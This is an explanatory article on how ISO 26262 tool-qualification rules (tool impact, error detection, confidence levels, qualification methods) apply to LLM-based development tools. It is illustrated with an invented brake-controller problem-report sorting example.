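# AI tools in ISO 26262 development: tool qualification, confidence thresholds and independent verification

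## Functional safety, AI tools and the automatic sorting of engineering work

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Carmakers and their suppliers follow it when they develop brakes, steering, airbags and other systems whose malfunction could injure someone. Its requirements cover both the product and how engineers develop it, including the software tools they use. Many of those tools now contain large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text that can write, summarise and classify documents and code. An LLM can make plausible mistakes, and an engineer who relies on its output may carry them into a vehicle. ISO 26262's rules for tools that can fail unnoticed are older than LLMs, and engineers now have to work out how to apply them to a tool whose behaviour nobody specified line by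 line.

### Hazards, ASILs and work products

Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. A hazard is a potential source of harm to people, such as a car braking hard when neither the driver nor any other system has commanded it. Because only unreasonable risk must be absent, a system can meet the standard and still carry a residual risk that society accepts.

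The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It excludes electric shock, fire, radiation and similar dangers unless a malfunction of the electronics directly causes them. A revision is under way, and ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists a working draft of the vocabulary part whose comment period closed on 3 March 2026.

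Work under the standard starts with a concept phase, in which engineers describe the system, look for hazards and rate them. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, carried out this phase for the US road-safety regulator, using the first edition of the standard. Their system was an ordinary hydraulic brake with antilock braking, traction control and electronic stability control. They identified nine vehicle-level hazards, including unintended deceleration and insufficient deceleration. They then wrote 201 operational scenarios, such as driving at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic through a sharp bend, and used them to rate each hazard on three scales.

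| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
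| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

Exposure means how likely the vehicle is to be in the driving situation, and controllability means how well the people involved could still avoid the harm. The three classes determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. The standard gives the level in a lookup table, which a simple sum reproduces. If no class is zero, the three class numbers add up to 10 for ASIL D, 9 for C, 8 for B and 7 for A. A total below 7 gives QM, for "quality management", which means the firm's ordinary quality process is enough. A fatal, uncontrollable event (S3, C3) in a very common driving situation (E4) is therefore ASIL D, while the same event in a very rare situation (E1) is only ASIL A.

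A hazard takes the rating of its worst scenario. The nine brake hazards ranged from QM to ASIL D, and Becker and colleagues point out that a hazard may be rated low because the situation is rarer or easier to control, even if the possible injury is just as severe. The rating also depends on the system under study. Unintended yaw (rotation about the car's vertical axis) may get a lower ASIL as a brake hazard than as a steering hazard, because the brake analyst assumes that the driver can still steer. Such assumptions are harder to justify for brakes without a hydraulic back-up. In a thesis on purely electromechanical brakes, Schrade concluded that the system must guarantee low decelerations at ASIL D.

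The engineers derive a safety goal from each hazard. This is a top-level requirement that inherits the hazard's ASIL, and the engineers derive more detailed requirements from it. In the brake study, eight safety goals led to 198 functional safety requirements before anyone had designed a circuit or written code. Design, implementation, integration and testing follow, then production, operation, service and decommissioning. This whole sequence is called the safety lifecycle. Engineers usually draw its development part as a V, with the design steps going down the left side and the tests going up the right. The V reflects the rule that every development step has a corresponding step in testing, according to Aptiv's *What Is Automotive Functional Safety?*, a supplier's introduction to the field.

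Each step must produce something that another person can examine, such as a hazard analysis, a requirements specification, a software design, source code or a test report. The standard calls these results work products. Reviewers must confirm that the important ones provide what ISO calls "sufficient and convincing evidence" of their contribution to functional safety. Nobody can tell whether a finished brake controller is safe enough for ASIL D just by looking at it, so the case for its safety rests largely on the work products. An error in one of them can matter as much as a hardware defect.

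### Random hardware failures and systematic faults

Functional safety deals with two kinds of failure. A random hardware failure, such as a cracked solder joint or a transistor breakdown, happens at an unpredictable moment in a part's life. Over many parts, such failures follow a statistical pattern, so engineers can estimate a failure rate, compare their design with target values, and add a second sensor or a monitoring circuit where one part alone is not reliable enough.

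A systematic failure results from a mistake in the design, the manufacturing process or the documentation, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. If a brake controller's software reads a wheel speed in the wrong unit, every car with that software will malfunction in the same situation until the design is changed. A second controller running the same software gives no protection, because it will make the same error at the same moment.

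Nobody can measure the failure rate of an undiscovered design mistake, so ISO 26262 addresses systematic faults by requiring a disciplined process, with methods of specification, review and testing that become stricter as the ASIL rises. In this respect, an ASIL is a set of obligations on the developer, and "ASIL D" does not mean a certain small probability of failure.

Software tools can contribute to systematic faults in two ways. A code generator may write a wrong instruction into the product, or a test tool may report a pass for software that failed, leaving an engineer's earlier mistake undetected. ISO 26262 grades each use of a tool by this risk on a scale called the tool confidence level, which is unrelated to the confidence scores that AI models output.

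LLMs fit the category less neatly than compilers because the same question can produce different answers at different times. The faults they cause are still systematic, because once an engineer accepts a wrong answer, the mistake enters a work product and can reach every vehicle in the series.

### AI in the vehicle and AI in the engineering office

Discussions of AI and ISO 26262 often concern software that runs in the car. *Harmonizing Generative AI and ISO 26262 for Safe and Intelligent ADAS Systems* (2026), for example, examines AI that interprets radar signals for driver assistance, with conventional, deterministic software supervising it. The model is part of the product and runs while the car is moving, so a wrong output can affect the car's behaviour within moments.

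Tool qualification, the process of showing that a tool is fit for a stated use, concerns AI used to develop the car rather than AI that runs in it. If an LLM makes an error when drafting a requirement, the error can affect the car only through a work product, perhaps years later, and only if everyone who handles that work product misses it. This gives engineers more opportunities to catch the mistake, but it also makes it easy for each of them to assume that someone else has.

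Such tools now have uses at nearly every step of development. *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 60 publications and describes LLMs that answer questions about requirements documents, turn requirements into formal models, generate C code and derive test scenarios from traffic regulations. These uses attract interest partly because a single vehicle can have hundreds of thousands of requirements. In *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026), an LLM extracts a model of the software's behaviour from written requirements. Automatic checks then look for exceeded time budgets, broken chains of cause and effect and missing safety reactions before any code goes onto the target hardware.

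Other tools are used directly in safety analysis. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, describes a prototype assistant that would identify hazards, assess their risks and derive safety requirements, and cites the cost of safety engineering as a reason for it. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* covers a related task, in which engineers list the ways each component can fail and what happens when it does. In the paper, an LLM reads the components and signals from architecture diagrams and fills in the analysis form, including the ratings.

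Sorting gets less attention than these, though it is an obvious job for a language model. Development and operation steadily produce problem reports, change requests and complaints, and somebody has to decide which are relevant to safety. NHTSA, the US regulator behind the brake study, has said that its staff screen more than 30,000 complaints from vehicle owners a year.

These uses differ in how much harm a mistake can do and in how easily anyone would notice it. *Culture Clashes* (2026), a paper on LLMs in the engineering of safety-critical systems, classifies them by the autonomy of the model, the impact of its output and how observable the resulting artefact is. Sorting does poorly on observability. Generated code has to compile and pass static analysis and tests, but a "not safety-related" label undergoes no such checks, and it usually means that the people best able to notice a mistake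 never open the report.

It is hard to say precisely how many engineers use such tools, partly because most surveys come from firms with something to sell. Perforce (2026), a vendor of development tools, polled 450 automotive development professionals and announced in March that 71 per cent use AI in product design. The AI chapter of Perforce's *2026 State of Automotive Software Development Report* (2026) describes the same 71 per cent as implementing AI "in their vehicles", so the figure probably mixes AI built into vehicles with AI used to develop them.

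RunSafe Security, which sells protection for embedded software (the software built into devices), asked about tools more directly in a 2025 survey. According to Design Development Today's *Report Details AI and Security Gaps for Embedded Software*, 80.5 per cent of respondents used AI tools in embedded development and 83.5 per cent had put AI-generated code into production systems. Embedded development extends beyond cars, and Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development*, on the same survey, also mentions power grids, medical equipment and industrial plants.

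Use of generative AI seems to be uneven across tasks. All nine project partners who answered a short questionnaire from Petrovic and colleagues used it, most of them for code and only one for requirements. The sample is too small to prove much, but their explanation is credible. Most of the tools were commercial services, and firms do not like to send confidential requirements to someone else's servers. A model that a firm runs on its own machines would remove that obstacle.

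### Threshold routing

The ambitions for AI go well beyond its present use. idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026) announces a European project of more than 50 partners that expects AI to support up to 80 per cent of engineering tasks in the long term. Jan Reich, who leads safety engineering at Fraunhofer IESE, warns there that faster development gains little if the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe, arrives months late. In the Perforce poll, 44 per cent of respondents named verification and validation as the most time-consuming work, and the firm also reported leaner development teams.

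If engineers must read everything an AI tool produces, much of the expected saving disappears. With threshold routing, they read only part of it. The tool gives each output a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, which comes from the model or from software around it and is meant to estimate how likely the output is to be right. The firm sets a threshold. Outputs that score at or above it pass without human review, and the rest go to a person. A firm can also restrict the rule to certain outputs, for instance by specifying that only one kind of label can skip review and sending all others to an engineer regardless of score.

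This can appeal to managers because specialists spend their hours on the cases that the tool marks as doubtful, and the firm can lower the threshold when the queue grows too long. But specialists don't review the cases in which the tool has a high score and is wrong, so the arrangement is less cautious than their involvement makes it look. Petrovic and colleagues found that a human expert usually remained in the loop to catch inconsistent or wrong results in the workflows they reviewed. They considered direct, unverified use of LLM output almost impossible because the models invent plausible content.

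### A running example: problem reports for a brake controller

The following case and its numbers are invented. A supplier developing a brake controller receives 10,000 problem reports a year from test drivers, software testers, workshops and customers. One report may describe a misspelt message in a diagnostic tool, another a pedal that felt soft after a cold start. Of the 10,000 reports, 500 are safety-related, meaning they describe something that could contribute to a hazard.

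A safety-related report needs a safety engineer to find out what happened, judge the risk and make sure somebody corrects the fault. ISO lists the management of such safety anomalies among the main changes in the 2018 edition. Other reports belong in the ordinary quality queue, where staff prioritise them by customer impact and cost.

The supplier uses an LLM-based tool to tell the two apart. The tool labels each report "safety-related" or "not safety-related" and gives a confidence score for the label. Reports labelled "not safety-related" with a score of 0.95 or more go straight to the quality queue, and no safety engineer sees them. There are 8,000 of these a year, of which 40 are actually safety-related. The other 2,000 reports go to a safety engineer.

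## How ISO 26262 classifies a software tool

Clause 11 of ISO 26262 Part 8, "Confidence in the use of software tools", contains the rules for development tools. Engineers first evaluate how a tool could go wrong in a particular use and whether anyone would notice. This determines the tool confidence level (TCL) for that use. Engineers can use the tool without qualifying it at TCL1, but must qualify it for that use at TCL2 or TCL3.

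### When the clause applies

The clause applies to a software tool only if an activity required by the standard relies on the tool working correctly and nobody fully examines or verifies the tool's relevant outputs. *Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* (Conrad, Sandmann and Munier, 2011) gives this condition from the final draft of the first edition. A payroll program is outside the clause because no safety activity relies on it. A tool that drafts test cases is outside it if engineers check every draft completely before they use it.

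The second edition still emphasizes reliance. It describes the aim of qualification as evidence that "the user can rely on the correct functioning of a software tool", as quoted in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021). Bagnara is a professor at Parma and technical head of BUGSENG, which makes code-checking tools. ISO (2018) lists guidance on software tools among that edition's changes, so a firm that wants to claim the exemption should check the condition against the current text.

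The brake supplier's sorting tool meets the condition under threshold routing. The supplier has to manage safety anomalies, which it can only do once someone recognises that a report describes one. For 8,000 reports a year, the supplier relies on the tool to recognise anomalies, and no safety engineer examines the labels.

If a safety engineer read every report, the supplier could argue that the clause no longer applied, but it would gain little. It would need evidence that engineers examine every label, and the same evidence would support a TCL1 classification, which also requires no qualification. Classifying the tool also records the reasoning, which will be useful when someone proposes to let some labels through unread. A firm cannot skip a requirement because it seems unnecessary. According to ISO, it must either tailor its safety activities in a way that shows the requirement does not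 apply, or justify the non-compliance and evaluate that justification under Part 2.

### What the firm has to plan

Before using a tool, engineers must identify it and determine its configuration, its intended use, the environment it will run in and the highest ASIL of the affected systems. Bagnara's summary of the clause also includes the qualification methods.

The configuration can matter as much as the choice of tool. Bagnara gives the example of the C programming language, whose 1999 standard leaves 112 behaviours for each compiler to define. With at least two options for each, there are more than 2<sup>112</sup> (about 5 × 10<sup>33</sup>) possible versions of the language. A code checker has to use the same version as the compiler, and changing one compiler option can make the checker analyse the wrong code.

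For the sorting tool, the configuration includes the exact model, the prompt, the definitions of the two labels, the 0.95 threshold and the software that produces the score. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 changes the tool's configuration even though the model is the same, because reports that used to go to a safety engineer may go to the quality queue. The environment includes the server that runs the model. A supplier that rents the model as an online service needs to know when the provider replaces the model. Otherwise, the supplier cannot say which version it evaluated.

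The highest ASIL for the example is D, because the hazards of a braking system go up to ASIL D and a problem report could concern any of them. The ASIL does not affect the TCL, but it does affect which qualification methods the engineers choose later.

### Tool impact and tool error detection

The evaluation consists of two judgements. The first, tool impact (TI), is whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related system or leave an existing error undetected. Engineers may choose TI1 only if they can argue that neither is possible, and every other case is TI2. *ISO 26262 - Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs* (Slotosch, Wildmoser et al.) also assigns TI2 if nobody can answer the question, and calls for written reasons for either choice.

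Tool error detection (TD) measures how confident engineers can be that their process will prevent a tool malfunction, or detect it and the wrong output that follows. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 means medium, and TD3 covers all other cases. Bagnara describes TD3 as "low or unknown", so a firm that doesn't know whether it would notice an error has to choose TD3. Tool impact (TI) and TD together determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

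| | TD1 (high) | TD2 (medium) | TD3 (all other cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 (no possible impact) | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 (possible impact) | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

These definitions contain no percentages, so engineers have to argue for "high" or "medium" in words, and two competent people may disagree. Siemens, which sells chip-design software, calls TD subjective in *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* and considers TD1 hard for a vendor to claim without good evidence. Thörn et al. (2022) say in *Quality assuring the quality assurance tool* that the estimate should be conservative when TI or TD is unclear.

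Slotosch and colleagues show how the judgement works for a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code. If the compiler mistranslates part of the brake software, tests that compare the software's outputs with reference values will very probably reveal the error. But the same compiler also translates the test program, and a mistake there can make the test miss errors in the brake software, whether the compiler or a developer made them. The engineers therefore need a different check for compiler errors in the test program, such as repeating the tests with another compiler before release.

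Firms can also use the table to avoid qualifying a tool. They usually cannot remove a tool's potential to do harm, but they can add checks to their process until TD1 is justified, which puts the tool at TCL1.

### What "confidence" means here

People who work with the standard explain the name "tool confidence level" (TCL) in opposite ways. Bagnara's slides translate TCL1 as "low confidence", while Siemens translates it as a "high level of confidence", though both are referring to the same table. Bagnara means the confidence that users need to have in the tool itself, which can be low if the process would catch the tool's errors. Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* also defines the TCL as the confidence that the tool's use requires. Siemens means the confidence that users already have that an error will not get through, which is high in the same situation.

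Eclipse S-CORE's *Tool Management Plan*, from an open-source project for automotive software, replaces the three levels with "LOW" confidence, which means a tool needs qualification, and "HIGH" confidence, which means it does not. Someone who had learned the levels from Bagnara's slides would reverse the two and qualify exactly the tools that don't need it. It is safer to remember what a level requires, such as no further evidence for TCL1, than whether its confidence is called high or low.

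AI tools often report confidence scores of their own, but no formula converts these scores into a tool confidence level (TCL). Engineers determine the TCL by judging a particular use of the tool. If one sorting tool reports 0.99 for every label, another reports no score, and nobody checks the labels of either, the two tools have the same TCL.

### Why a certificate does not settle the matter

Since TD depends on the process around a tool, the same tool can have different TCLs in different firms, or in two projects at one firm. Bagnara points out that a compiler needs less evidence, or none, if engineers verify the machine-level code by hand. A tool that checks coding rules needs more evidence if the firm uses its results to justify skipping tests.

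The aim is to classify each tool accurately for one's own use, but vendors sometimes advertise a TCL as if it were a property of the product. Siemens objects to claims that a tool has "achieved" TCL2, and to the idea that TCL2 is better than TCL1 because it takes more work. Semiconductor Engineering's *Understanding How to Assess Tool Confidence Levels for ISO 26262* reports that some chip designers make the opposite mistake and think every tool must be TCL1.

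Bagnara goes further and calls all talk of "certified tools" a marketing hoax, because only the user can qualify a tool and the user remains responsible for it. exida sells such certificates and defends them in *What ASIL is a software tool*. It agrees that a tool does not receive an ASIL, and explains that one of its own ASIL D certificates means the tool met the relevant requirements for support tools in an assumed use. For that certificate, exida took TI2 and TD2 as the "worst case", which gives TCL2.

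This seems a reasonable service to buyers whose process matches the assumption, but the worst case the table allows is TCL3. A buyer who lets the tool's output through without an effective check is at TD3, and a certificate for TCL2 does not cover that use. Clause 11 requires a firm that takes over a TCL or a qualification from someone else to confirm that it is valid for the planned use before using the tool, as Siemens' *Confidence in the Use of Software Tools per ISO 26262* explains. The firm must repeat this check for significant updates, new uses and changes to the workflow. Siemens also warns against vendor reports that claim to cover all future versions, a claim that would be particularly hard to support for a language model whose provider replaces it every few months.

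### How engineers arrive at a classification

ISO 26262 specifies what the evaluation report must contain but leaves the procedure largely open. Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, describe one that works through a whole project:

1. List all the tools.
2. Interview the users and write down each use case, meaning what someone uses the tool for, when and how.
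3. Decide the tool impact of each use case.
4. List the ways in which the tool could fail in that use case.
5. For each failure, look for a measure in the process that would detect or prevent it, and estimate its TD.
6. Determine the TCL.

The measures can be checks, which find an error after it has happened, or restrictions, which prevent it, for example by forbidding a function of the tool. The possible failure with the least effective measure determines the TCL of a use case. If engineers would catch nine possible failures and miss the tenth, the TCL depends on the tenth. The tool's TCL is that of its worst use case.

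In one of Wildmoser and colleagues' examples, engineers use an ordinary archive program to pack the files of a finished product. The program might corrupt a file, so its impact is TI2. To detect corruption, the engineers unpack the archive and use a second program to compare the files with the originals. The comparison program is therefore a tool in the chain as well as a check on another tool.

Thinking of all the failures is the hard part. One method, borrowed from hazard analysis in the process industry, is to combine each output of the tool with guide words such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong". For the brake supplier's list of labels, "too few" suggests that a report could disappear without a label, which the supplier would notice by comparing the number of reports received with the number labelled. "Too many" suggests duplicate entries. "Wrong" suggests a harmless report labelled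 "safety-related", or a safety-related report labelled "not safety-related".

Wildmoser and colleagues also tried listing the functions inside each tool and asking how each function could fail. This took significantly more effort, partly because outsiders often do not know how a tool works internally. The list is useful if the tool turns out to need qualification, because the engineers then know which functions to test most thoroughly. They would have trouble making such a list for an LLM, which has no separate piece of code that recognises a brake fault, so the supplier has to work from the outputs.

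Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* gives the results of such an analysis for Reactis, the company's program for testing software and models. The analysis rates a false report of a runtime error TD1 and a missed runtime error TD3. Most other pairs of false alarms and missed errors have similar ratings, because an engineer will investigate a false alarm and find nothing wrong, whereas a missed error gives nobody a reason to investigate. Reactive Systems generally classifies Reactis as TCL3 because most use cases include at least one failure rated TD3.

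The company also considered user mistakes. An engineer might, for instance, turn off overflow detection temporarily and forget to turn it back on. Reactis cannot detect whether a setting is intentional, but it prints the settings in every test report so that somebody may notice. A supplier with a sorting tool could likewise print the tool's threshold in every report.

### An analysis of 37 tools

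Slotosch and colleagues, from the Munich firm Validas and the chipmaker Infineon, applied this approach to 37 tools used to develop automotive software that works closely with the hardware. They found 136 use cases, from requirements to maintenance. Developers who used the tools then reviewed the list of possible errors and measures, removing some and adding others.

The team first counted only the checks and restrictions that were already part of the development process. On this basis, 11 of the 37 tools were at TCL2 or TCL3 and would have needed qualification. The team then added further measures, most of which took little effort. One was to log every compiler call and have someone inspect the log for wrong options. With no change to the tools themselves, these measures moved ten of the 11 to TCL1, and one remained at TCL2.

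The analysis took between half a day and five days per tool, with an average of two days. To show that this effort was worthwhile, Slotosch and colleagues compared it with a ready-made classification from the literature. Classifying 25 of the tools with that scheme took only an hour, but 12 of them then needed qualification. Assuming ten days per qualification, this would take 120 days, compared with 60 days for analysing the same 25 tools in detail and qualifying one.

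The ready-made scheme could not classify the other 12 tools, so the comparison leaves them out. Including the detailed analysis of all 37 tools raises the total to 84 days, still less than 120. But the estimate excludes the time people spend on the added checks in every later project, and Validas has an interest in the result because it developed the analysis software. The figures are good evidence that low-effort checks can replace a lot of qualification work in a conventional tool chain. They are weaker evidence for AI tools, because a wrong compiler option in a log file is much easier to recognise than a wrong label on a problem report.

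### The sorting tool in three arrangements

For the brake supplier, the malfunction that matters is the tool labeling a safety-related fault report as harmless. For example, a test driver writes that the pedal felt soft after a cold start, the tool labels the report "not safety-related", and the report goes to the quality queue. If the tool instead labels a harmless report as safety-related, a safety engineer loses some time reviewing it but will see that it is harmless.

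The supplier's tool is TI2, even though it only sorts reports and writes no code. Slotosch and colleagues accept TI1 for a tool that sends no data to the safety-related parts of the product and plays no role in verification, but the sorting tool does play a role in verification. Some of the reports come from software testers, and the label determines whether a safety engineer looks into what they found. Wildmoser and colleagues allow TI1 only if a tool failure can neither put a safety-related fault into the product nor leave one undetected. The sorting tool cannot introduce a fault, but it can leave one undetected by mislabelling a report.

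Clause 11 also covers tools that write no code. Wildmoser and colleagues include requirements databases, version control systems and small helper programs in their analysis. itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)* says that the clause applies to modelling, test and analysis tools as much as to compilers, and Iskande, in *ISO 26262 Essentials*, lists misleading results in numerical safety analyses among the dangers of unqualified tools. Eclipse S-CORE's *Concept Description* goes further and requires a TCL for any tool that helps generate any work product. The closest comparison may be with the tools that people use to label training data for AI in vehicles, which also only attach labels. Model Engineering Solutions' *Tool Management for Compliance* considers clause 11 a suitable way to deal with them.

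The tool is TI2 whether or not anyone reviews the labels, because TI describes what the tool could do if it failed. The review counts under TD, and a firm that also used it to argue for TI1 would be counting it twice. The three arrangements below therefore differ only in TD.

**A safety engineer checks every label.** This arrangement can support TD1, and so TCL1, if the engineer reads the report and judges it independently of the label. That condition is hard to meet, because with 10,000 reports a year the engineers have to read about 40 every working day, and 19 out of 20 are harmless. If they start to skim the reports and confirm whatever label they see, the supplier can claim TD2 at best. Only evidence can show how often reviewers do this. The tool also saves very little work, since people still read every report.

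**Threshold routing.** The threshold sends doubtful cases to a person, but it does not catch a wrong label with a high score, because a report with a high score passes. That is the malfunction here, and the engineers have to find a measure for each malfunction. The threshold therefore would not support a supplier's claim of at least medium confidence, even though 460 of the 500 safety-related reports (92 per cent) reach a safety engineer.

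A check inside the tool can still be useful. Slotosch and colleagues accept a checksum that the same tool calculates after writing software to a circuit board's memory, because it compares the memory with what should be there. A confidence score has no such reference. It comes from the model that chose the label, or from software around it, and if the model has misunderstood the report, the score may be just as wrong as the label. Slotosch and colleagues warn of a similar problem when two separate tools share a component, since one defect can affect both.

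This leaves detection to chance, such as someone in the quality queue realising that a soft brake pedal is dangerous, or another driver reporting the same fault in different words. Unless the supplier trains the quality staff to send such reports back, and can show that they do, it has no basis for claiming medium confidence. Threshold routing is therefore TD3, and the tool is at TCL3.

With **threshold routing and a later random audit**, a safety engineer regularly reads a random sample of the 8,000 reports that passed. This improves on threshold routing alone because the supplier can estimate how often the tool is wrong and stop using it if the rate is too high. But a small sample catches only a small share of the wrong labels, and the other mislabeled reports stay in the quality queue. The audit also comes late, so the software may already be in cars by the time an engineer reads the report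 about the soft pedal.

Whether this qualifies as TD2 depends on how one reads the definition, which covers both the malfunction and the resulting wrong output. An audit may well reveal that the tool is malfunctioning but miss most of the wrong labels. The supplier could reasonably argue for TD2 if it completed the audit before each software release, took a large enough sample, and had engineers reread the whole batch whenever they found a wrong label. If the audit only produces a figure for the next quarterly meeting, TD3 is the appropriate classification. Neither kind of audit justifies TD1.

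The choice between TD2 and TD3 affects how demanding the qualification is, but the supplier must qualify the tool either way. Eclipse S-CORE's simplified scheme leads to the same result without that choice, because it has no middle category. The tool needs qualification if the process is not guaranteed to detect or prevent an error.

### The third edition

Sources disagree about how far the revision of ISO 26262 has progressed. The Serbian institute's register shows ISO opening a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026, in which national standards bodies vote on a complete draft of Part 8. The ballot would close in early January 2027. The Albanian register lists the revision at the earlier working-draft stage.

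*Automotive Standards Update*, a July 2026 post by the consultancy Omnex, gives a slower schedule, with a second draft expected in the fourth quarter of 2026, the ballot draft a year later and publication in the second quarter of 2028. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) had projected publication sometime in 2027. The register entry is more specific and more likely to be right about the ballot, but the ballot date does not show how long ISO will need to deal with the comments.

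None of these sources describes a change to the rules for tools. The draft's scope still lists "confidence in the use of software tools", and the gaps Omnex wants the committees to close mostly concern AI and automated driving functions in the vehicle. The draft also exempts systems already under development when the new edition appears. A supplier working on a brake controller today can therefore expect to classify its tools under the 2018 rules.

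## How a tool is qualified, and where a learned model does not fit

The brake supplier's sorting tool is classified as TCL3 and handles reports about systems up to ASIL D, so the supplier has to qualify it before relying on its labels. ISO 26262's four qualification methods suit a tool with a written specification, a stable version and a maker who keeps records, but a language model rented over the internet may have none of these.

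### The four methods

A firm can qualify a tool based on its past experience with it, a method the standard calls increased confidence from use. *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, a 2013 slide deck from the German testing company TÜV SÜD, lists the conditions. The firm must have used the tool for the same purpose, in comparable use cases and a comparable environment, and must have enough data on how long and how often it was used. The tool's specification must not have changed. The firm must also have recorded the tool's errors systematically, because a lack of complaints proves little without such a record.

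In an evaluation of the tool development process, an assessor checks the maker's working practices against a suitable national or international standard. The assessor needs access to the maker's internal procedures, so vendors tend to commission this work themselves. Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, had the certifier SGS TÜV Saar assess many of its processes and gives customers the results, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1*.

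A firm validates a software tool mainly by testing it, and has to show that the tool meets the requirements for its stated purpose. The firm must analyse any malfunction that occurs during the tests, including its possible consequences and ways to avoid or detect it. It must also examine how the tool reacts to abnormal conditions, such as incomplete input or undocumented settings. The vendor can supply the tests if they include the user's use cases.

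A tool can be qualified through development in accordance with a safety standard, which means the maker builds it much like safety-related product software. The maker can follow ISO 26262, the general functional safety standard IEC 61508 or the aviation standard DO-178. None of them fully applies to development tools, so the maker selects the relevant requirements. In 2013, TÜV SÜD knew of no automotive tool whose maker had followed ISO 26262 completely.

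The standard rates each method as recommended (+) or highly recommended (++), depending on the tool confidence level and the ASIL.

| Where the tool is used | Experience from use | Process evaluation | Validation | Built to a safety standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL A or B, at TCL2 or TCL3 | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| ASIL C, at TCL2 | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| ASIL C, at TCL3 | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| ASIL D, at TCL2 or TCL3 | + | + | ++ | ++ |

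These ratings come from TÜV SÜD's slides on the first edition. The compiler maker TASKING publishes the same ratings. Bagnara also gives the same ratings for TCL3 at ASIL C and D, taken from the 2018 edition.

The methods are alternatives, and the firm has to choose an appropriate combination of them. A reader of the Semiconductor Engineering article took this to mean that a TCL3 tool at ASIL D needs both of the highly recommended methods, but the article accepts validation alone at any ASIL. Guo (2022) uses "and/or" for the methods in *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)*, a post from the chipmaker Renesas.

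The standard rates qualification methods differently for TCL2 and TCL3 only at ASIL C. The brake supplier gains less than it might expect from arguing that a later audit justifies TD2 instead of TD3, because at ASIL D the standard recommends the same methods either way.

### How engineers validate a compiler

A compiler is a good candidate for validation because the standard for its programming language defines what a correct translation must do. A tester can write a small program, work out the right result from the standard and compare it with what the compiled program does. Bagnara expects a compiler test suite to contain tens of thousands of such tests. The compiler's user has to run them in its own environment, with the exact configuration it uses in production.

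Bagnara explains that the supplier can't rely on thorough testing of its brake software to reveal a bad translation into machine code. Tests that fully cover the source code, on a strict measure of how thoroughly they exercise its conditions and decisions, may cover only 50 to 80 per cent of the machine code.

His example is a short function that adds up a series of numbers. A single test with the input 1 runs every line of the source, and without optimisation it also runs every machine instruction. With aggressive optimisation, the compiler creates a separate path that handles several numbers at once for larger inputs. The test never runs this path, so it cannot reveal a mistake there.

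Even a well-tested compiler has bugs, but engineers can work around the ones they know about. If a compiler is known to mistranslate a certain kind of loop at the highest optimisation level, they can forbid such loops, search the code for them or choose a lower level. Semiconductor Engineering names release notes and the supplier's online support centre as places to find known bugs during validation. This approach works only if engineers can describe what triggers a bug.

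A new version of a tool may fix known bugs and introduce unknown ones, so evidence from the old version is no longer sufficient. Many chip-design firms therefore run regression tests, comparing the new version's outputs with earlier outputs that they know to be good. A TÜV SÜD certificate is also valid only for the versions it names. Elektroniknet's *Erweitertes TÜV-Zertifikat für Code-Coverage-Analyser* reports that TÜV SÜD recertified a test-coverage tool for version 10.3.

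The repeated effort is manageable for conventional tools because vendors can package most of it in a qualification kit. Bagnara estimates that a good kit, with documentation, tests and the software to run them, cuts the user's work by a factor of ten to a hundred.

### Applying the methods to a hosted language model

Suppose the brake supplier rents the model in its sorting tool as an online service and tries each method in turn.

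A tool's history of use remains valid only while the tool stays the same. If the provider replaces the model or the supplier rewrites the prompt, the supplier's earlier experience was with a different tool. An engineer who updates a compiler can read the change notes and judge which functions the changes affect. But adding one sentence to a prompt may alter the labels of unrelated reports, and nobody can tell which ones by reading the sentence.

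Even an unbroken history would be poor evidence under threshold routing, because fewer malfunctions are recorded when fewer labels are checked. If nobody in the quality queue recognises the 40 safety-related reports that end up there each year, the supplier's records will show 8,000 labels and no malfunctions.

An assessor would need the provider's cooperation to evaluate the development process. *AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026), a set of slides from the embedded-software firm Wind River, lists the AI's training and the explainability of its decisions among the open concerns. A provider could in principle give an assessor access, as Synopsys did. The assessor could then check whether the provider controls its versions, tests each release and announces changes.

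Even with this evidence, the supplier would still know little about how the model handles brake reports. For a validated compiler, each requirement of the language standard can be traced to its tests. The provider of a general-purpose model has no requirement about soft brake pedals to trace. Guo notes that machine learning developers often specify requirements through data that describes the situations a model should handle. The supplier does not control that data and usually cannot see it.

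Validation looks more promising, since anyone can test a model from outside. The supplier could define "safety-related" in a page of text and have safety engineers label a few thousand old reports, but these examples would not amount to a specification. The right label for a report unlike any of them is a matter of judgement, and two experienced engineers may disagree about it, which is rarely a problem when writing compiler tests.

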